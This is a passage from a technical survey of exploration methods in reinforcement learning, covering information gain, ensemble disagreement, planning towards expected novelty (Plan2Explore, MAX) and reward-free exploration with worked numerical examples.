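Suppose an agent enters a room with a single light. It assigns probability 1/2 to the light being random, like room B, and 1/4 each to the light always showing +1 or always showing −1. Both signs are equally likely on the first visit, so H(h) is 1 bit. H(h|w) is 0.5 bits, because only a random light leaves any uncertainty, and it leaves 1 bit with probability 1/2. The expected information gain is the difference, 0.5 bits.

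If the light shows +1, the agent can rule out a light fixed at −1, and it now expects another +1 with probability 3/4. H(h) falls to 0.81 bits and H(h|w) is still 0.5, so the expected information gain from the next visit is 0.31 bits. If that visit shows −1, the light must be random. Both entropies are then 1 bit and the gain stays at zero, even though the light is no easier to predict.

Several fields use this quantity under different names. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022) traces it to Lindley's 1956 work on experimental design and identifies it with two methods for choosing which examples a classifier should learn from. One of these methods comes from *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011), which interprets it as a search for the input for which plausible parameter values disagree most about the outcome.

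*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) proves that information-gain rewards fade to zero once the agent is sufficiently certain how its environment works. However, the reward doesn't depend on whether the knowledge is useful. For example, an agent can earn up to 100 bits by learning the states of 100 unknown lights, but only 1 bit from a light that shows which of two corridors leads to the exit. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) makes a related objection in ordinary machine learning, that learning more about a model's parameters may do little to improve the predictions that matter.

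### VIME

Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, estimate information gain after the fact. The agent acts, sees the outcome and receives a reward for how much the outcome changes its beliefs about the weights of its forward model:

r_int = KL(new belief ‖ old belief)

If the agent updates its beliefs exactly, the average of this reward over the outcomes it expects equals the expected information gain.

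The forward model is a Bayesian neural network, which has a bell curve for each weight instead of a single number. Suppose that an observation moves one weight's curve from a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 to a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4. The divergence is then

½·(0.4²/0.5² + 0.2²/0.5² − 1) + log(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.12 nats

The method treats the weights as independent, so it can add up their divergences. For each transition, it calculates how far one training step would move the weights' probability distributions, and rewards the agent for the size of that change. To save time, it trains the network only at intervals, on batches of stored experience, rather than after each transition.

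Houthooft and colleagues tested VIME on three simulated tasks that gave a reward only for success: driving a car out of a valley, swinging a pole upright and making a cheetah-like robot run forward. An agent that explored by adding random noise to its actions almost never reached the goal. An agent rewarded for prediction error did not do well either, while VIME reached the goal in most cases. Each observation contained at most 20 numbers, and the forward models had only one or two hidden layers of 32 or 64 units.

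The form of the model's beliefs also affects exploration. *Noisy Natural Gradient as Variational Inference* (2017) replaced VIME's distribution, which treats the weights as independent, with a richer one, and exploration became considerably more efficient on all three tasks tested. The policy algorithm was the same, so the improvement probably came from better estimates of uncertainty.

### Five models in place of one

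Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, considered Bayesian networks hard to scale to images, and used five ordinary forward models instead. Each model starts with different random weights and trains on its own bootstrap sample, which is a random selection from the agent's experience that can include the same transition more than once. If the sample is as large as the full record, it leaves out about 37% of the transitions. The reward is the variance of the predictions:

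r_int = (1/k)·Σ‖f_i(x, a) − f̄(x, a)‖²

Here k is the number of models, f_i is the prediction of model i and f̄ is the average prediction.

Suppose the five models predict 0.9, −0.4, 0.2, 1.1 and −0.8 for room B before training. Their average is 0.2, and the squared distances from it sum to 2.66. Dividing by four, the usual way to estimate a variance from five samples, gives a disagreement of 0.665. The formula above divides by five and gives 0.532, but a constant factor doesn't change which room gives the larger reward.

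Each model learns to predict the average of what it has seen, so after enough visits all five predict values close to 0. If they predict 0.02, −0.01, 0.03, −0.04 and 0, their disagreement is below 0.001. The squared prediction error is still about 1, but an agent rewarded for disagreement now gets almost no reward for staying.

Disagreement is measured by the variance of the models' predictions, not of their errors. If the outcome is 0 and two models predict +1 and −1, their errors are the same size even though the models disagree. In Atari games without added noise, Pathak and colleagues found that rewarding the variance of errors worked much worse than rewarding disagreement. Rewarding disagreement worked as well as rewarding prediction error, or slightly better, in most of these games.

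### Tests with noise

Pathak and colleagues then tested disagreement in three settings with noise:

- In a handwritten-digit test like the one for LPM, disagreement fell almost to zero whether the next digit was predictable or random. Prediction error remained higher when it was random.
- In the Unity maze, disagreement and prediction error did about equally well without the television, and disagreement did better with it.
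- In Atari games with sticky actions, disagreement beat the earlier methods. In *Pong* it started slightly more slowly than prediction error in random features but ended with a higher score.

*CIG* (Joseph, Fechner and colleagues, 2026) compared several intrinsic rewards in the same world-model agent on generated grid worlds, and its results also support rewarding disagreement. With noise that depended on the agent's actions, the methods without an ensemble fell to almost no successes, while the two based on disagreement kept solving the tasks.

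### Differentiating through the reward

An agent can calculate the disagreement between its models before it acts, because disagreement depends only on the models themselves. It can also calculate the gradient of this reward with respect to the action, which shows how to change the action to increase the reward. Prediction error depends on what happens after the action, so an agent rewarded for it has to try actions to find out which ones produce a high reward.

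Pathak and colleagues used this to train the policy directly with gradients, much as one trains a classifier. In the driving game *Enduro*, combining these gradients with ordinary reinforcement learning sped up learning. On a simulated robot arm with one object on the table, learning to touch the object was about ten times faster with the gradients than with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm.

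They also tried the method on a real robot arm, which had to choose among about 1.6 million combinations of position, angle and grip. After 700 interactions, they tested the arm on objects it had never handled. It touched an object in about 67% of attempts, compared with 17% for random actions and 1% for a policy that REINFORCE had trained on prediction error. The test had only 80 attempts, but the difference between 67% and 17% is too large to be chance. The 1% result is harder to interpret because that policy differed in both reward and training method.

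The agents in these experiments sought disagreement only a short way ahead. Seeking it several steps ahead requires the models to predict a sequence of future states, which the next section covers.

Suppose the agent in the four rooms calculates the reward in advance, and its five models start with a disagreement of 0.665 about every room. The models all train on the same observations, and each prediction moves 0.5% of the way towards the latest one. The disagreement then falls to 0.24 after 100 visits and 0.03 after 300, in rooms A, B and C alike. The noise in room B doesn't trap the agent, but an untried door always offers the largest reward, so the agent falls into the pit after 2.5 choices on average, just as it does when it counts visits. Using disagreement as a penalty instead of a reward would keep it out.

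### When agreement is not knowledge

*Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin et al., 2020) explains why disagreement should approximate information gain. Sekar and colleagues assume that one of the models in the ensemble is correct, that all are equally likely to be, and that each predicts a Gaussian of the same fixed width. The entropy of the prediction given the model, H(h|w), is then the same everywhere, so the action with the largest information gain is the one with the largest entropy across the whole ensemble, H(h). H(h) has no simple formula, but it is large when the models' predictions are far apart, so they use the variance of the predicted means in its place.

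This works only if the models differ where data are missing, which isn't guaranteed. Models with the same architecture can fail to learn the same patterns. If the signs in room B alternate, five models without memory will all learn to predict 0. Because they agree, the agent will leave, even though a model with memory could have learned the rule.

Bai, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained three models on a similar digit test in *Variational Dynamic for Self-Supervised Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. When the next digit was random, each model tended to predict a blurred average of the possibilities. This agreement is useful for ignoring noise, but none of the models had learned that the next image would be a clear digit.

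Models can also become too alike during training. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) cites evidence that ensemble members converge on similar internal representations when they learn from shared targets, and uses a count-based estimate for its reward instead. That evidence concerns networks that predict returns, so it may not apply equally to forward models.

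The models in a small ensemble may also agree by chance. If their predictions are normally distributed, the estimated variance for a single feature is typically off by about 70% with five models and about 25% with 32. *An Adversarial Objective for Scalable Exploration* (Bucher, Schmeckpeper and colleagues, 2020) tested a related measure of disagreement in a maze. An agent using this measure covered more of the maze than one using the paper's own method when the ensemble had 16 or more models, but did much worse with small ensembles.

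The models also have to converge where data are plentiful, and noise slows this down. If each model predicts the average of a bootstrap sample of n outcomes, the variance between the models is about σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of the noise. In room B, this variance is 0.01 after 100 visits. In a room that shows +10 or −10, it takes 10,000 visits to fall to 0.01. The reward eventually fades, but strong noise can keep attracting the agent for a long time.

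In practice, disagreement between models measures mostly epistemic uncertainty, but it also reflects some noise until the models have seen enough data. This may help explain why noise reduced the ensemble agent's coverage by a third in Hou and colleagues' MountainCar test. *Ensemble-MIX* (2025) describes earlier work that used differences between ensemble members to detect noisy states.

Variance is also an imperfect substitute for entropy when some places are noisier than others. Suppose the models' predictions have a variance V of 0.04 in two rooms, but the noise has a variance of 0.01 in one and 1 in the other. If the agent's beliefs about the average outcome follow a bell curve, one observation gives an information gain of

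½·log(1 + V/σ²)

The information gain from a visit is 0.80 nats in the quiet room and 0.02 in the noisy one. The agent would learn roughly 40 times as much in the quiet room, but the disagreement reward is the same for both. Sekar and colleagues note that their method still measures what the agent can learn about the average outcome. It gives no reward for learning how large the noise is.

Variance can also overstate the information gained when models' predictions are far apart. Joseph and colleagues point out that learning which of M models is correct yields at most log₂ M bits of information, or 2.3 bits for five models. If the noise is small, an observation can identify the correct model both when the predictions are 10 apart and when they are 1,000 apart, but the variance is 10,000 times as large in the second case.

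Their own reward takes the logarithm of the sum of the disagreement and an estimate of the noise, so differences much smaller than the noise hardly affect it. It also reduces the reward for disagreement that repeats within one imagined sequence. In one of the grid worlds without added noise, the agent solved the task about ten times as often as an agent that used the same ensemble but was rewarded for plain disagreement. But the noise estimate is a single number for the whole world, so the quiet and noisy rooms above would still give the same reward.

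### Cheaper estimates of uncertainty

An ensemble takes several times the memory and computation of a single forward model. In Bai and colleagues' comparison, the disagreement method's forward models had 26.5 million parameters in total, compared with 2.65 million for the single model in a prediction-error agent. Bucher and colleagues note that many video prediction models each need a whole graphics processor, so an ensemble would need several. They instead train a second network to distinguish real sequences of events from predicted ones. The agent then chooses the actions whose predicted results this network rates least realistic.

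Plou, Murillo and Martinez-Cantin (2024), in *Active Exploration in Bayesian Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation*, estimate uncertainty from a single trained network. One of their methods, the Laplace approximation, measures how quickly the network's fit to the data worsens as its weights move away from their trained values. If changing a weight barely affects the fit, the data don't pin down its value, so the method gives that weight a wide bell curve of plausible values. Another method, Monte Carlo dropout, makes repeated predictions with random parts of the network switched off and measures how much the predictions vary.

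They compared both with an ensemble of 32 models on a simulated running robot. Calibration error measures the mismatch between the estimated uncertainty and the actual prediction errors, so lower is better.

| Method | Calibration error | Training time | Memory relative to the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-model ensemble | 0.075 | 123 s | 1 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.048 | 40 s | 1/16 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.085 | 34 s | 1/32 |

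The two methods that use less time and memory also collected data that led to higher rewards on later running and flipping tasks. On a simulated robot arm, all three methods performed about equally well. The reductions in time and memory are clear, but the calibration result comes from only one simulated robot. Results for dropout are also mixed, since Pathak and colleagues had found that it did worse than an ensemble in Atari games with sticky actions.

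Another way to reduce computation is to keep the ensemble but make its members small by having them predict a world model's latent state instead of images. *InDRiVE* (2025) applies this to simulated driving and prevents the ensemble's training from altering the world model, so that disagreement between the members keeps reflecting epistemic uncertainty.

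## Planning towards expected novelty

Most of the rewards described so far measure novelty after the agent has arrived somewhere. An agent with a world model can instead estimate how novel a place will be before going there, and plan a route to it. Sekar and colleagues call this estimate expected novelty.

### The trouble with looking back

A retrospective reward for novelty arrives too late to be useful, because the visit that produces the reward also removes the novelty. Suppose an agent faces ten doors and gets a reward of 1 the first time it opens each door and 0 afterwards. Its estimate of each door's value starts at 0 and moves 10% of the way towards each reward it receives from that door.

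The estimate for the first door the agent opens rises to 0.1. On the next visit the reward is 0 and the estimate falls to 0.09, then 0.081, and so on. It never reaches 0, so an agent that always picks the highest estimate keeps returning to this door and leaves the other nine closed. Random steps would eventually lead it to another door, but it would then keep returning to that one. *Model-Based Active Exploration* (Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez, 2019) calls this over-commitment.

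Disagreement between models offers a way out, because the agent can calculate it even for doors it has never opened.

### MAX

The algorithm that Shyam and colleagues propose, MAX, trains several forward models and scores each action in each state by

u(s,a) = H(average prediction) − average of H(each model's prediction)

This is the information gain from the previous section, with the models representing the agent's beliefs. Suppose three models predict whether an action leads left or right. If two assign probability 1 to left and the third assigns probability 1 to right, the average prediction has an entropy of 0.92 bits and each model's prediction has zero entropy, so u = 0.92. If all three assign probability 0.5 to each direction, both terms are 1 bit and u = 0, as it should be for noise.

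MAX then uses u as the reward in a simulated world. At each simulated step, a randomly chosen model generates the next state. The agent looks for the behaviour that collects the most u, carries it out in the real world and retrains the models on what happened.

One test was a chain of 50 states. The agent started near the left end, and the left and right actions were swapped in about half of the states, so an agent that always chose the same action would not get far along the chain. MAX tried every transition within about 15 episodes, while two reactive agents based on DQN had tried 40% of them after 60 episodes. One of the DQN agents had a perfect record of its visits and received a bonus for every new transition, so a better measure of novelty would not have helped it. But both DQN agents were also trying to earn the chain's extrinsic reward, while MAX only explored, and MAX used more computation.

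A test with a simulated four-legged robot in a U-shaped maze gives a fairer comparison. One of the reactive agents used the same kind of reward as MAX but trained its policy only on real experience. Shyam and colleagues regularly retrained every agent's policy from scratch, with rewards recalculated by the latest models, so no agent was pursuing outdated rewards. MAX still reached the far end of the maze in 40 episodes, by which time the reactive agents were about halfway. Its advantage must come largely from considering places it had not yet visited.

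Noise slowed MAX's exploration but didn't stop it. When Shyam and colleagues made the chain's leftmost state random, the models' predictions about it took a while to converge. Their disagreement about this state, which was close to the starting point, outweighed the fainter signal from unexplored states far to the right.

### Plan2Explore step by step

MAX worked with compact descriptions of the state, such as joint positions. Sekar and colleagues built an agent called Plan2Explore that plans towards novelty using camera images alone. It works as follows:

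1. The agent collects a few episodes by acting at random.
2. It trains a world model on everything it has stored. An encoder turns each image into 1,024 features, and a recurrent network combines them with past observations into a latent state. The network learns to predict the next latent state from the present one and an action.
3. It trains five small networks alongside the world model. Each predicts the features of the next image from the latent state and the action. The variance of the five predictions is the intrinsic reward.
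4. It trains an exploration policy on sequences that the world model generates, a process known as training in imagination. Each sequence starts from a stored observation. The policy picks an action, the five networks determine the reward, and the world model supplies the next latent state. Another network estimates the reward to be had after the sequence ends.
5. It runs the exploration policy in the real environment, stores the new experience and returns to step 2.

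The policy therefore learns to reach places where the networks currently disagree, even when getting there requires several steps it has never taken. The agent can simulate thousands of sequences in parallel because it doesn't have to generate images.

After exploration, the researchers supply a reward function for a task. The agent uses this function to label its stored experience and learns to predict the reward from the latent state. It then trains a new policy in the same world model to maximize the predicted reward. In a zero-shot test, the agent performs the task without further practice in the environment. In a few-shot test, it first gets a little practice with the reward.

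### How well Plan2Explore did

Sekar and colleagues tested the agent on 20 control tasks with simulated bodies, such as balancing a pole or making a cheetah-like robot run. The agent received only 64 × 64 pixel images as input, and results were averaged over three runs. The main comparison was with Dreamer, an agent with the same kind of world model that received the task reward throughout.

In the zero-shot test, after 3.5 million steps of exploration, Plan2Explore averaged 564 points out of a possible 1,000. An agent that sought prediction error averaged 489, one that explored at random averaged 342, and Dreamer averaged 695. Plan2Explore scored highest among the agents without rewards on 10 of the 20 tasks, and it beat Dreamer on two. Sekar and colleagues say that it "almost matches" Dreamer, but that description is generous because Plan2Explore closed about 63% of the gap between random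 exploration and Dreamer.

Some of the comparisons used only eight tasks, chosen for features such as sparse rewards and long planning horizons. The table gives the average scores on those eight. In the few-shot test, the agents explored for a million steps and then trained with the reward for another 150,000, while Dreamer had the reward for all 1.15 million.

| Agent | Zero-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|
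| Plan2Explore | 637 | 644 |
| Prediction error | 442 | 538 |
| Disagreement, looking one step ahead | 227 | 259 |
| MAX, adapted to images | 172 | 210 |
| Random exploration | 218 | 155 |
| Dreamer, with task reward | 702 | 700 |

The agent in the third row tests the effect of planning. This agent, which Sekar and colleagues call retrospective, seeks disagreement but cannot plan more than one step beyond its stored experience. It did hardly better than random exploration in the zero-shot test, so most of Plan2Explore's success on these tasks depends on planning further ahead.

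The comparison with prediction error tests the choice of reward, because the agent rewarded for prediction error also planned. Sekar and colleagues trained a network to predict the error in advance, so that this agent could plan towards high predicted error.

On the other twelve tasks, Plan2Explore averaged 515 and the prediction-error agent 521, so Plan2Explore's overall lead comes entirely from the eight selected tasks. Disagreement may be the better reward only when exploration is hard, or the selection of tasks may have favoured it by chance. Three runs per task are too few to distinguish these explanations.

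In a further experiment, Dreamer learned to make the cheetah run forward, but when it had to make the cheetah run backward or flip using the same world model, it did about as badly as an agent trained on random data. Plan2Explore, which had explored without a task, did well on all four tasks.

### When imagined novelty is not real

Planning towards novelty assumes that places that look novel in the model are novel in the world. A planner picks the plan with the highest estimated novelty, so it tends to pick one whose novelty is overestimated. If 256 plans are equally novel and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with the same spread, the chosen plan's novelty will be overestimated by about 2.8 standard deviations on average.

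In *Second Thoughts*, Tran and Yu (2026) measured how often a planner's predictions come true, though for task rewards rather than novelty. At 9,000 points in simulated manipulation tasks, they tried both the planner's choice and the ordinary policy's choice from the same state. The planner's choice led to a higher return in about 33% of cases. This rose to only 42% in the tenth of cases where its predicted advantage was largest relative to the noise. Ties counted against the planner, so its choice wasn't necessarily worse in the other cases.

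Overestimates do less harm when the goal is to explore. An agent that visits a place because its models disagree about it collects data that reduces the disagreement. Shyam and colleagues argue that this also protects later tasks, since the agent will have corrected errors that a reward-seeking planner might otherwise exploit. The protection was incomplete in their own maze, where none of the methods could learn a task from the model. They suggest that errors accumulated over long simulated sequences. If each simulated step has a 2% chance of going wrong, only 36% of 50-step sequences will be free of errors.

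The correction also fails when the models agree on something false or all leave something out. Plan2Explore's five networks all receive the same latent state. If the encoder fails to encode a small lever in the image, the networks can't disagree about what the lever does, and the agent won't plan to pull it.

An agent can find a closed door interesting without imagining the room behind it, as long as the networks disagree about what opening the door will show. But if the plan continues past the door, the model has to fill in the room from what it has learned. *EpicWorldModel* (Feng, Ost and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to find a fridge outside its field of view. If the fridge was on the right in the training data, a model that predicts a single future will show it on the right, even in a kitchen where it is on the left.

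This would happen at room D in the four-room example. Before its first visit, the agent has only seen rooms from which it returned to the hall, so its world model will probably predict a return from room D as well. The agent therefore plans to look inside and come back. Room D is a pit, which should change the plan, but none of the futures the agent imagines include the pit.

An agent can also count the same novelty several times in one plan, because it doesn't update its models while planning. Suppose two untried transitions are worth 0.92 bits each. A plan that crosses each of them five times seems to be worth 9.2 bits, as much as one that tries ten different transitions. In a deterministic world, the real gain from the first plan is at most about 1.8 bits. Shyam and colleagues saw this in the chain, where MAX planned to go back and forth between pairs of uncertain states. Joseph and colleagues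 reduce the problem by giving less reward for repeated disagreement.

### Practising goals

Plan2Explore needs a reward function before it can perform a task. *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models* (Mendonca, Rybkin and colleagues, 2021) replaced the reward function with an image of the desired result. Its agent, LEXA, trains two policies, an explorer and an achiever, in one world model. The explorer seeks disagreement, as in Plan2Explore. The achiever practises reaching images picked at random from the agent's experience, so everything the explorer discovers becomes a possible goal.

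The achiever needs a measure of how close it is to its goal. Mendonca and colleagues tried the similarity between latent states and a learned estimate of the number of steps between two images. Similarity worked better when the goal was a body pose. The step estimate worked better when the goal involved objects, because similarity gave too much weight to matching the position of the robot's arm, which is easy to do.

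In a simulated kitchen, LEXA reached 37.5% of the goals with the step estimate and 6% with similarity, while none of four earlier methods exceeded 0.3%. Two of those methods used LEXA's explorer and still reached none of the goals, so finding interesting states was not enough by itself. In a task with two bins and two blocks, though, LEXA needed a separate explorer to discover the more interesting things to do.

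*Planning Goals for Exploration* (2023) changes how LEXA picks practice goals. The agent chooses goals that would be good places to start exploring from, instead of picking them at random.

### Balancing novelty against a task

When there is a task from the start, the agent has to weigh novelty against reward. Sukhija, Coros and colleagues (2024), in *MaxInfoRL*, build this into the probability of choosing each action:

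π(a|s) ∝ exp(Q(s,a)/α + I(s,a))

The agent picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/α + I), where Q is the estimated return, I is the expected information gain in nats and α is a temperature. If action A has an estimated return 1 higher than action B, but B is expected to give 0.5 nats more information, then with α = 10 the agent picks B about 1.5 times as often as A. With α = 0.1, it picks A more than 13,000 times as often as B. The full method gives randomness and information separate weights and adjusts the weight on information automatically, so researchers don't have to set it by hand for each task.

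MaxInfoRL uses expected novelty without simulating future trajectories. An ensemble estimates the information gain of each action, but the rest of the learning algorithm uses only real experience. Sukhija and colleagues report that adding MaxInfoRL to several standard algorithms gave the best results on all the tasks they tried, including image-based tasks in which a simulated humanoid learns to walk and run.

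### Asking another model what is interesting

An agent that seeks disagreement may spend its time falling over in unusual ways. *SENSEI* (2025) also rewards the agent for reaching interesting situations. A vision-language model, trained on images and text, compares pairs of images and picks the more interesting one. A smaller model learns a reward from these choices, and the agent's world model learns to predict that reward from its latent state. The agent can then evaluate imagined situations as well as real ones.

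The *SENSEI* agent heads for situations that score as interesting, and from there it seeks disagreement. In both environments, it collected more task reward while exploring than Plan2Explore did, although neither agent was optimizing for that reward. People designed the tasks, and the vision-language model learned from data that people made, so its scores probably contain information about which tasks to expect. This advantage over Plan2Explore is useful in a robot, but it makes the result weaker evidence about curiosity itself.

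### Planning agents from 2026

EpicWorldModel uses expected novelty while performing a task, to find a goal it can't yet see. Its world model generates several possible futures for each sequence of actions, and the planner picks the sequence with the lowest value of

(average distance to the goal) − β·(variance among the futures)

With β above zero, the robot prefers to look where it can't predict what it will see. Feng and colleagues tested this in a simulated kitchen. When less than half of the fridge was visible at the start, the robot reached it in five of six attempts with the variance term and one of six without. When the fridge was almost fully visible, the term slightly reduced the number of successes, from 21 of 22 attempts to 19.

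In a large maze, removing the variance-seeking term lowered the success rate from 83.5% to 76.5% for one version of the model and from 85.5% to 79.5% for another. These figures come from single training runs. With other numbers of generated futures, the effect ranged from a loss of 1 percentage point to a gain of 2.5, so the benefit in the maze is uncertain. Most of the improvement over an earlier model that predicts only one future came from generating several futures, not from seeking variance.

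The variance here comes from a single model, so it includes random noise as well as uncertainty about what the model hasn't learned. This does no harm in a kitchen where the robot can find the fridge by looking once, but it leaves the robot vulnerable to the noisy-TV problem.

The agent in *Second Thoughts*, SDI, also does without an ensemble. From one latent state, it imagines five different action sequences and estimates the task return of each. It also imagines the current policy's own sequence several times over, to see how much the return varies by chance. The exploration bonus is

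b = (spread of returns across different sequences) / (spread across repeats of one sequence)

If the first spread is 3 and the second is 1, the choice of action seems to matter and the bonus is 3. If both are 3, the differences may be chance and the bonus is 1. The bonus can be high even in a thoroughly familiar place, so it doesn't measure novelty. Tran and Yu designed it that way because knowing how a place works is different from making progress on a task. The bonus fades out after the agent's first success.

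SDI also has a planner, but it follows a plan only if the predicted advantage over its ordinary policy is more than twice the chance variation. It matched or beat the best of five other agents on 15 of 18 control tasks. Its average success rate on ten robot-arm tasks was 84%, compared with 60% for the next best agent and 5% for Plan2Explore.

These results give little evidence about the effect of the exploration bonus. On the three tasks that need the most precision, SDI succeeded 53% of the time, and 32% when it followed every plan. An agent with a permanent bonus and no planner succeeded 6% of the time, slightly less than the agent SDI builds on, which succeeded 8% of the time. Tran and Yu did not test a version of SDI that kept its rule for accepting plans but had no bonus, so the gains may come mainly from the planner and that rule.

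## Exploring before any task is given

Plan2Explore explores before it receives a task. In reward-free exploration, the formal version of this problem, an agent without extrinsic reward must gather experience good enough to solve whatever task it receives later.

### One dataset for every task

*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) divides reinforcement learning into two phases. In the exploration phase, the agent plays K episodes of H steps each and records what happens. In the planning phase, it can no longer act in the world. It receives a reward function, which assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each action in each state, and must return a policy whose expected return is within ε of the best possible return. The same data must work for every reward function, even one designed by an adversary, and a good algorithm needs few episodes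 to collect it.

Jin and colleagues prove that their algorithm needs at most

K = c·(H⁵S²A·ι/ε² + H⁷S⁴A·ι³/ε)

episodes. S is the number of states, A is the number of actions and c is a constant. The factor ι is log(SAH/(pε)), where p is the permitted chance of failure. When ε is small, the first term dominates. They also prove that every algorithm with this guarantee needs at least about H²S²A/ε² episodes. The two bounds therefore agree on S, A and ε, apart from logarithms, and leave a gap of H³.

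An agent that knows its single reward function from the start needs only about H²SA/ε² episodes, while preparing for every task takes S times as many. With S = 100 states, A = 4 actions, H = 10 steps per episode and a tolerated loss of ε = 0.1, the formulas give, leaving out constants, 4 million episodes for one known task and at least 400 million for all tasks.

The extra factor of S arises because the reward is chosen after the data is collected. Suppose an action leads to one of 100 states with equal probability, and the agent has tried it 10,000 times. For a reward function fixed in advance, the agent's estimate of the average reward after this action is typically off by at most 0.5/√10,000 = 0.005, regardless of the number of states. But its estimate of how often each state occurs is slightly wrong. An adversary can then assign a reward of 1 to the states that came up too often and 0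 to the rest, so that the errors add up to about 0.04.

In general, with n tries and S equally likely next states, this worst-case error is about 0.4·√(S/n), so n has to grow in proportion to S to keep the error constant. There are SA state-action pairs, and if each needs a number of tries proportional to S, the total is proportional to S²A. Jin and colleagues prove their lower bound using a world of this kind, in which many states each lead to the same large set of final states with almost equal chances.

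The agent needs much less of this extra experience if there are few possible tasks. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) cites an algorithm for N reward functions that replaces S² with S·log N, where S is the number of states. For a thousand tasks, log N is about 7, so in a world of 100 states a factor of 100 becomes a factor of about 7. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) extends the guarantee to some worlds with too many states to list, where the number of episodes depends on the number of features that describe a state. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) argues that in worlds with linear structure, exploring before the reward is known is no harder than learning with a known reward.

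### Turning every state into a practice task

Jin and colleagues' algorithm invents its own rewards while it explores:

1. For each state s and each step h, it sets a reward of 1 for being in s at step h and 0 for everything else.
2. It runs an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on that reward and keeps the policies this produces. It changes them to choose a random action on reaching s at step h, so that the data will cover every action there.
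3. It repeatedly picks one of the saved policies at random, plays an episode and stores the result.
4. Once it has a real reward function, it estimates the transition probabilities from the stored data and computes the best policy for them.

Some states are so hard to reach that collecting enough visits to them would take too long. The algorithm can ignore any state that no policy reaches at a given step with probability above ε/(2SH²). There are at most SH such combinations of state and step, and reaching one loses at most H in reward, so ignoring them all lowers the expected reward by at most ε/2. Each remaining state and action appears in the data at least 1/(2SAH) times as often as it would under the policy most likely to reach it.

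Later algorithms dropped the invented tasks. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) directly reduces the error in the estimated value of every policy under every reward function. Ménard and colleagues then improved the bound further with an exploration bonus proportional to 1/n, where n is the visit count, instead of the usual 1/√n. Kolter and Ng proved that a 1/n bonus fades too fast for an agent seeking reward, but a reward-free explorer can use one because it sees no unlucky rewards to mislead it.

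### Model error, even coverage or distinct skills

The theory applies only when the agent can list the states. For larger worlds, *URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021) sorts the practical methods into three families. Knowledge-based methods include the ICM, random network distillation and ensemble disagreement. Data-based methods spread the agent's visits across states as evenly as possible. Competence-based methods learn a set of distinct skills.

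Even spreading means maximizing state entropy. If d(s) is the share of its time that the agent spends in state s, the entropy is

H(d) = −Σ d(s)·log d(s)

The entropy of the agent's state visits reaches its maximum, log S, when the agent spends equal time in each of the S states. Hazan and colleagues proposed an algorithm in 2018 for finding a policy that maximizes this entropy. Jin and colleagues show that a policy with entropy close enough to the maximum covers the world well enough for later tasks, but that finding one this way takes a number of samples that grows as S⁵.

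With images, the agent can't measure d(s) directly, so it uses distances between features. The method APT takes a random batch of past observations and rewards the agent for

r_int = Σ log‖z − z_j‖

where z is the feature vector of the current observation and the sum runs over its nearest neighbours z_j in the batch. Where the agent has spent a lot of time, the neighbours are close and the reward is low. In m dimensions, the density of past observations around z is roughly proportional to 1/distance^m, so the logarithm of the distance is a stand-in for −log d(s). A related method, ProtoRL, measures distances to the centres of clusters instead of to single observations.

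DIAYN, short for "diversity is all you need", learns skills. At the start of each episode, the agent draws a skill w at random and passes it to the policy. A second network q predicts the skill from the states z that the agent visits. The reward is log q(w|z) plus a constant. With four equally likely skills and a constant of log 4, the agent gets 1.39 when the network assigns probability 1 to the right skill and 0 when it assigns all four the same probability.

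In the four-room example, these goals produce quite different datasets. Suppose the agent has 1,000 episodes and makes one choice in each, so it loses only one episode if it falls into the pit.

| Goal | Room A | Room B | Room C | Room D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | a few | a few | nearly all | a few |
| Equal time in every room | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Equal time on every observation | 200 | 400 | 200 | 200 |
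| Two distinct skills (one solution) | 500 | 0 | 500 | 0 |

The agent that seeks learning progress ends with the best model of the lights in room C. A later task might reward seeing +1 in room B, but the agent's estimate of the probability of +1 there is typically off by 0.16 after ten visits, compared with 0.03 after 250. The skill learner may learn nothing about room B. Two skills that lead to rooms A and C are already perfectly distinguishable, so it gets no reward for trying another door.

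In the third row, the agent spends twice as much time in room B because that room shows two different observations. If room B had 100 random lights, an agent that maximized the entropy of its observations would spend almost all its time there, so this goal also has a noisy-TV problem. An agent that has to be ready for every reward function must visit the pit, since a later task might reward falling in.

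### The Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark

Laskin and colleagues built the benchmark (URLB) because earlier papers had used different tasks and learning algorithms. It has three simulated bodies (a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a robot arm), with four tasks each. An agent first practises for up to 2 million steps with only an intrinsic reward, then gets 100,000 steps with the task reward. The benchmark divides its score by the score an ordinary agent reaches after 2 million steps with the task reward. Laskin and colleagues tested eight methods with the same learning algorithm and ran each ten times. The methods made some progress, but none solved the benchmark.

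A year later, *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) reported near-optimal performance on the version of URLB with camera images. Its agent explored without reward, then adapted both its world model and its policy to the task. The paper notes as a caution that the environment hardly changes between the two phases, so a model learned in the first remains correct in the second. URLB therefore doesn't test whether exploring one environment prepares an agent for another. On a separate benchmark that changes how things look and behave, the agent still benefited from exploring first, so the result doesn't depend entirely on that similarity.

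### ExORL

Exploration can produce a dataset as well as a pretrained policy. In *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022) kept only the data. Their procedure, ExORL, lets an agent explore for a million steps, labels the stored transitions with a task's reward, and trains a new policy on them without further interaction with the environment. They collected data with the eight URLB methods and with random actions.

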